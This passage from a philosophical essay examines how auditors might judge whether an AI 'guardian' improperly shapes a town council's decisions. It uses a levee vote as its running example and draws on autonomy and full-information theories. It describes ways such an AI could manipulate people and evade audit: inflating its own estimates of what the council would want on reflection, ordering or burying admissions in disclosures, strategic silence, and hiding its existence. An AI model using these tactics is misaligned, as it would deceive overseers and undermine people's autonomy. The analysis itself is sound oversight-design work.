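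Yudkowsky noticed a similar loop in his own proposal. The AI was to work out what future people would want, but its output would be one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still working out how to order the steps so that the calculation would end. He also wanted the AI to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against the whole arrangement. By the same reasoning, auditors should ask whether a council would, on reflection, want a guardian before asking how it would vote on a levee.

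### Which order, and which self?

Even a fully informed council has to learn the facts in some order. Suppose councillors who hear about the ruined shops first end up at 0.85, while those who hear about the cost first end up at 0.65. The 0.75 is then only an average. If the guardian's advice moves the real vote to 0.70, the vote is higher than one of these considered judgements and lower than the other. A guardian that chose the order used in the calculation could make its influence look positive or negative.

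More information may not remove the problem. One of Sunstein's examples is Gretchen, who has no bias and enjoys fattening meals. When her employer puts salads at the front of the cafeteria, she eats salad and enjoys that too.

Yudkowsky treated unpredictability as part of the result. He called it spread and distinguished it from muddle, or self-contradiction, such as refusing a banana when offered one but complaining when not. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Auditors could similarly run the reflection in many orders and report a range. Silence, the answer and the speech would all still fall outside a range of 0.65 to 0.85, with the answer closest. But if careful councils could end up anywhere from 0.30 to 0.95, all three would count as compatible with reflection, and the baseline would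 no longer restrain the guardian.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person may not have a single fully informed self. A person's outlook changes over the years, so the informed version of someone at thirty may disagree with the informed version at sixty. He added that some ways of life can be judged only by living them, and that living one may make it impossible to experience another without bias. The informed self might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and finally remember them all. Sobel doubted that it could then judge each life fairly, or even stay sane. Because it had been so much better informed, it might also conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

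Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asked how we could compare a religious life with a secular one, or a life in the arts with one in business, when each would turn us into a different person with different loves and hates. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she also thought that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A version of the person changed by knowing everything may have lost that connection, and it is then unclear why the person should follow its advice.

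One reply, based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, replaces the single adviser with a parliament. Its members are versions of the person who have developed from different starting times and along different paths, and they vote and bargain. No member has to live every life, so none needs the amnesia. But someone has to select the members, and a parliament drawn mostly from lives with a guardian would probably favour keeping the guardian.

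Another reply is that an auditor needs only a useful estimate, whereas a philosopher defining a person's good needs a definition that works in every case. This is convincing for a single levee, because councillors can compare the cost of an earth bank with the cost of wet cellars without becoming different people. It is less convincing for the choice between a protected town and a self-reliant one. After thirty years, the people raised in each town would value its way of life, and the two groups might never agree, even if both were informed.

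### People who approve of what changed them

A guardian could also make people approve of its influence. Sunstein gives the harmless example of Jonathan, who liked talking on the phone while driving until a road safety campaign's vivid warnings changed his mind. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. But Sunstein also recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother after being tortured. Both men endorse the change afterwards, so endorsement alone can't show whether the influence was harmless.

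Pettigrew's test requires approval both before and after the change. It would protect Winston, but it would also forbid the warnings to Jonathan, who didn't want them. In Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences, designers could instead judge everything by one privileged reward function, but they would need a reason to choose that one.

Christman's test handles these cases better because it depends on the process of influence. Jonathan would probably not have resisted learning how dangerous phones are, whereas Winston did resist. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) draws a similar distinction between loving the piano and hating the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught it. In the same way, a councillor may be glad to have a levee and still object to the speech that frightened her into voting for it.

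Conditioning could be thorough enough to defeat this test too. Christman acknowledged that brainwashers could shape an entire life into a coherent whole. He also criticized Robert Young's view that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from, because conditioning might also have produced that attitude. His own safeguard is the rule against factors that inhibit self-reflection. An auditor applying it would have to recognize such factors in people who feel they are thinking clearly. Christman also conceded that tests about what someone would have resisted are "notoriously problematic", since irrelevant accidents could affect the imagined situation.

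For a town that has lived with one guardian for generations, I would be wrong to expect this test to give a clear answer.

 The residents would have learned from the guardian, or from people it had taught, what counts as thinking clearly.

### The guardian as judge in its own case

The council's considered judgement isn't written down anywhere, so someone has to estimate it. The guardian would be best at this, since it knows the most about floods and probably about the councillors too, but it also has the most to gain from the result. If it reported that a careful council would build with probability 0.60, then by that estimate its answer would have moved the council to exactly the right probability. If it reported 0.95, the frightening speech would look as if it had helped the council.

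Yudkowsky wrote that a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. He defined an extrapolation's distance as how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. He would let his proposed AI extrapolate further than a friend should, but he considered adding a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

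A town could require its guardian's estimate of what the councillors would decide on reflection to stay close to what they think now. The guardian would have to explain the estimate to the council, which could reject it. This would stop the guardian from claiming that the councillors secretly wanted something they found absurd. It offers less protection against a very persuasive guardian, which can make almost any estimate seem close to what the councillors think.

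The town could also estimate the figure without the guardian, following Sunstein's suggestion to see what informed people choose. It could give panels of residents several weeks, independent experts and all the flood records, and count how many panels favour the levee. One panel wouldn't be enough, because it gives only a single yes or no. If the true figure is 0.75, the standard error with *n* independent panels is

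$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

With 33 panels, the standard error is about 0.075, so 0.75 is two standard errors from the 0.60 that follows the guardian's answer. Several river towns could share the work. The weak point is that the experts may have learned most of their hydrology from a guardian.

### Disclosure

Auditors can test whether the guardian's influence survives disclosure, which avoids having to estimate a considered judgement. The guardian tells the council what it did to influence the vote and why, and the council votes again. Because the councillors now know how their opinions arose, they can answer part of Christman's question that was previously hypothetical.

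If the guardian admits that it chose its most alarming pictures to get the levee built, and the probability then falls by 0.25, from 0.95 to 0.70, at least that much of the speech's effect depended on the council not knowing the method. If the guardian instead gave a plain answer and then explained why it had mentioned the shops, the probability would likely stay near 0.60. A weaker version of the test checks only whether the guardian would be willing to explain itself. This version is easier to run, but it relies on the guardian's honesty about a hypothetical conversation.

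Developers could include such a test in the documents they use to train an AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its AI model Claude, and plays a crucial role in Claude's training. Its listed authors include several Claude models. If a guardian likewise helped write its own disclosure rule, it could influence which of its methods it had to disclose.

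Disclosure also has limits when the guardian acts openly. The effects of thorough conditioning would survive disclosure, as Christman's criticism of Young implies. A guardian could bury an important admission in a thousand pages of trivial ones, or order the admissions to do the least damage. The disclosure also comes from the guardian, so the guardian still influences the second vote.

A guardian that has done nothing has no method to disclose, but it may still have a reason for its silence. If it kept quiet about the shops because it would prefer the town not to build, an honest explanation would reveal this, and the council could then ask the question it had neglected. Disclosure can therefore reveal silence meant to influence the council, which wouldn't show up in a log of the guardian's actions.

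Disclosure can't detect reliance that nobody intended. The guardian could truthfully say that it had no plans for the levee and had never tried to affect the vote, and the probability would still be 0.40. To reveal the effect, the guardian would have to say that councils with a guardian build far fewer levees than they would on reflection, because they forget about the shops. Saying that would have much the same effect as answering the question about flood risk. It would also require an estimate of what the council would decide on reflection, and disclosure was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

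A guardian that hides its existence does badly on this test, although it scored zero on most of the others, because it can't explain any of its actions, or its silence, without revealing itself to the town.
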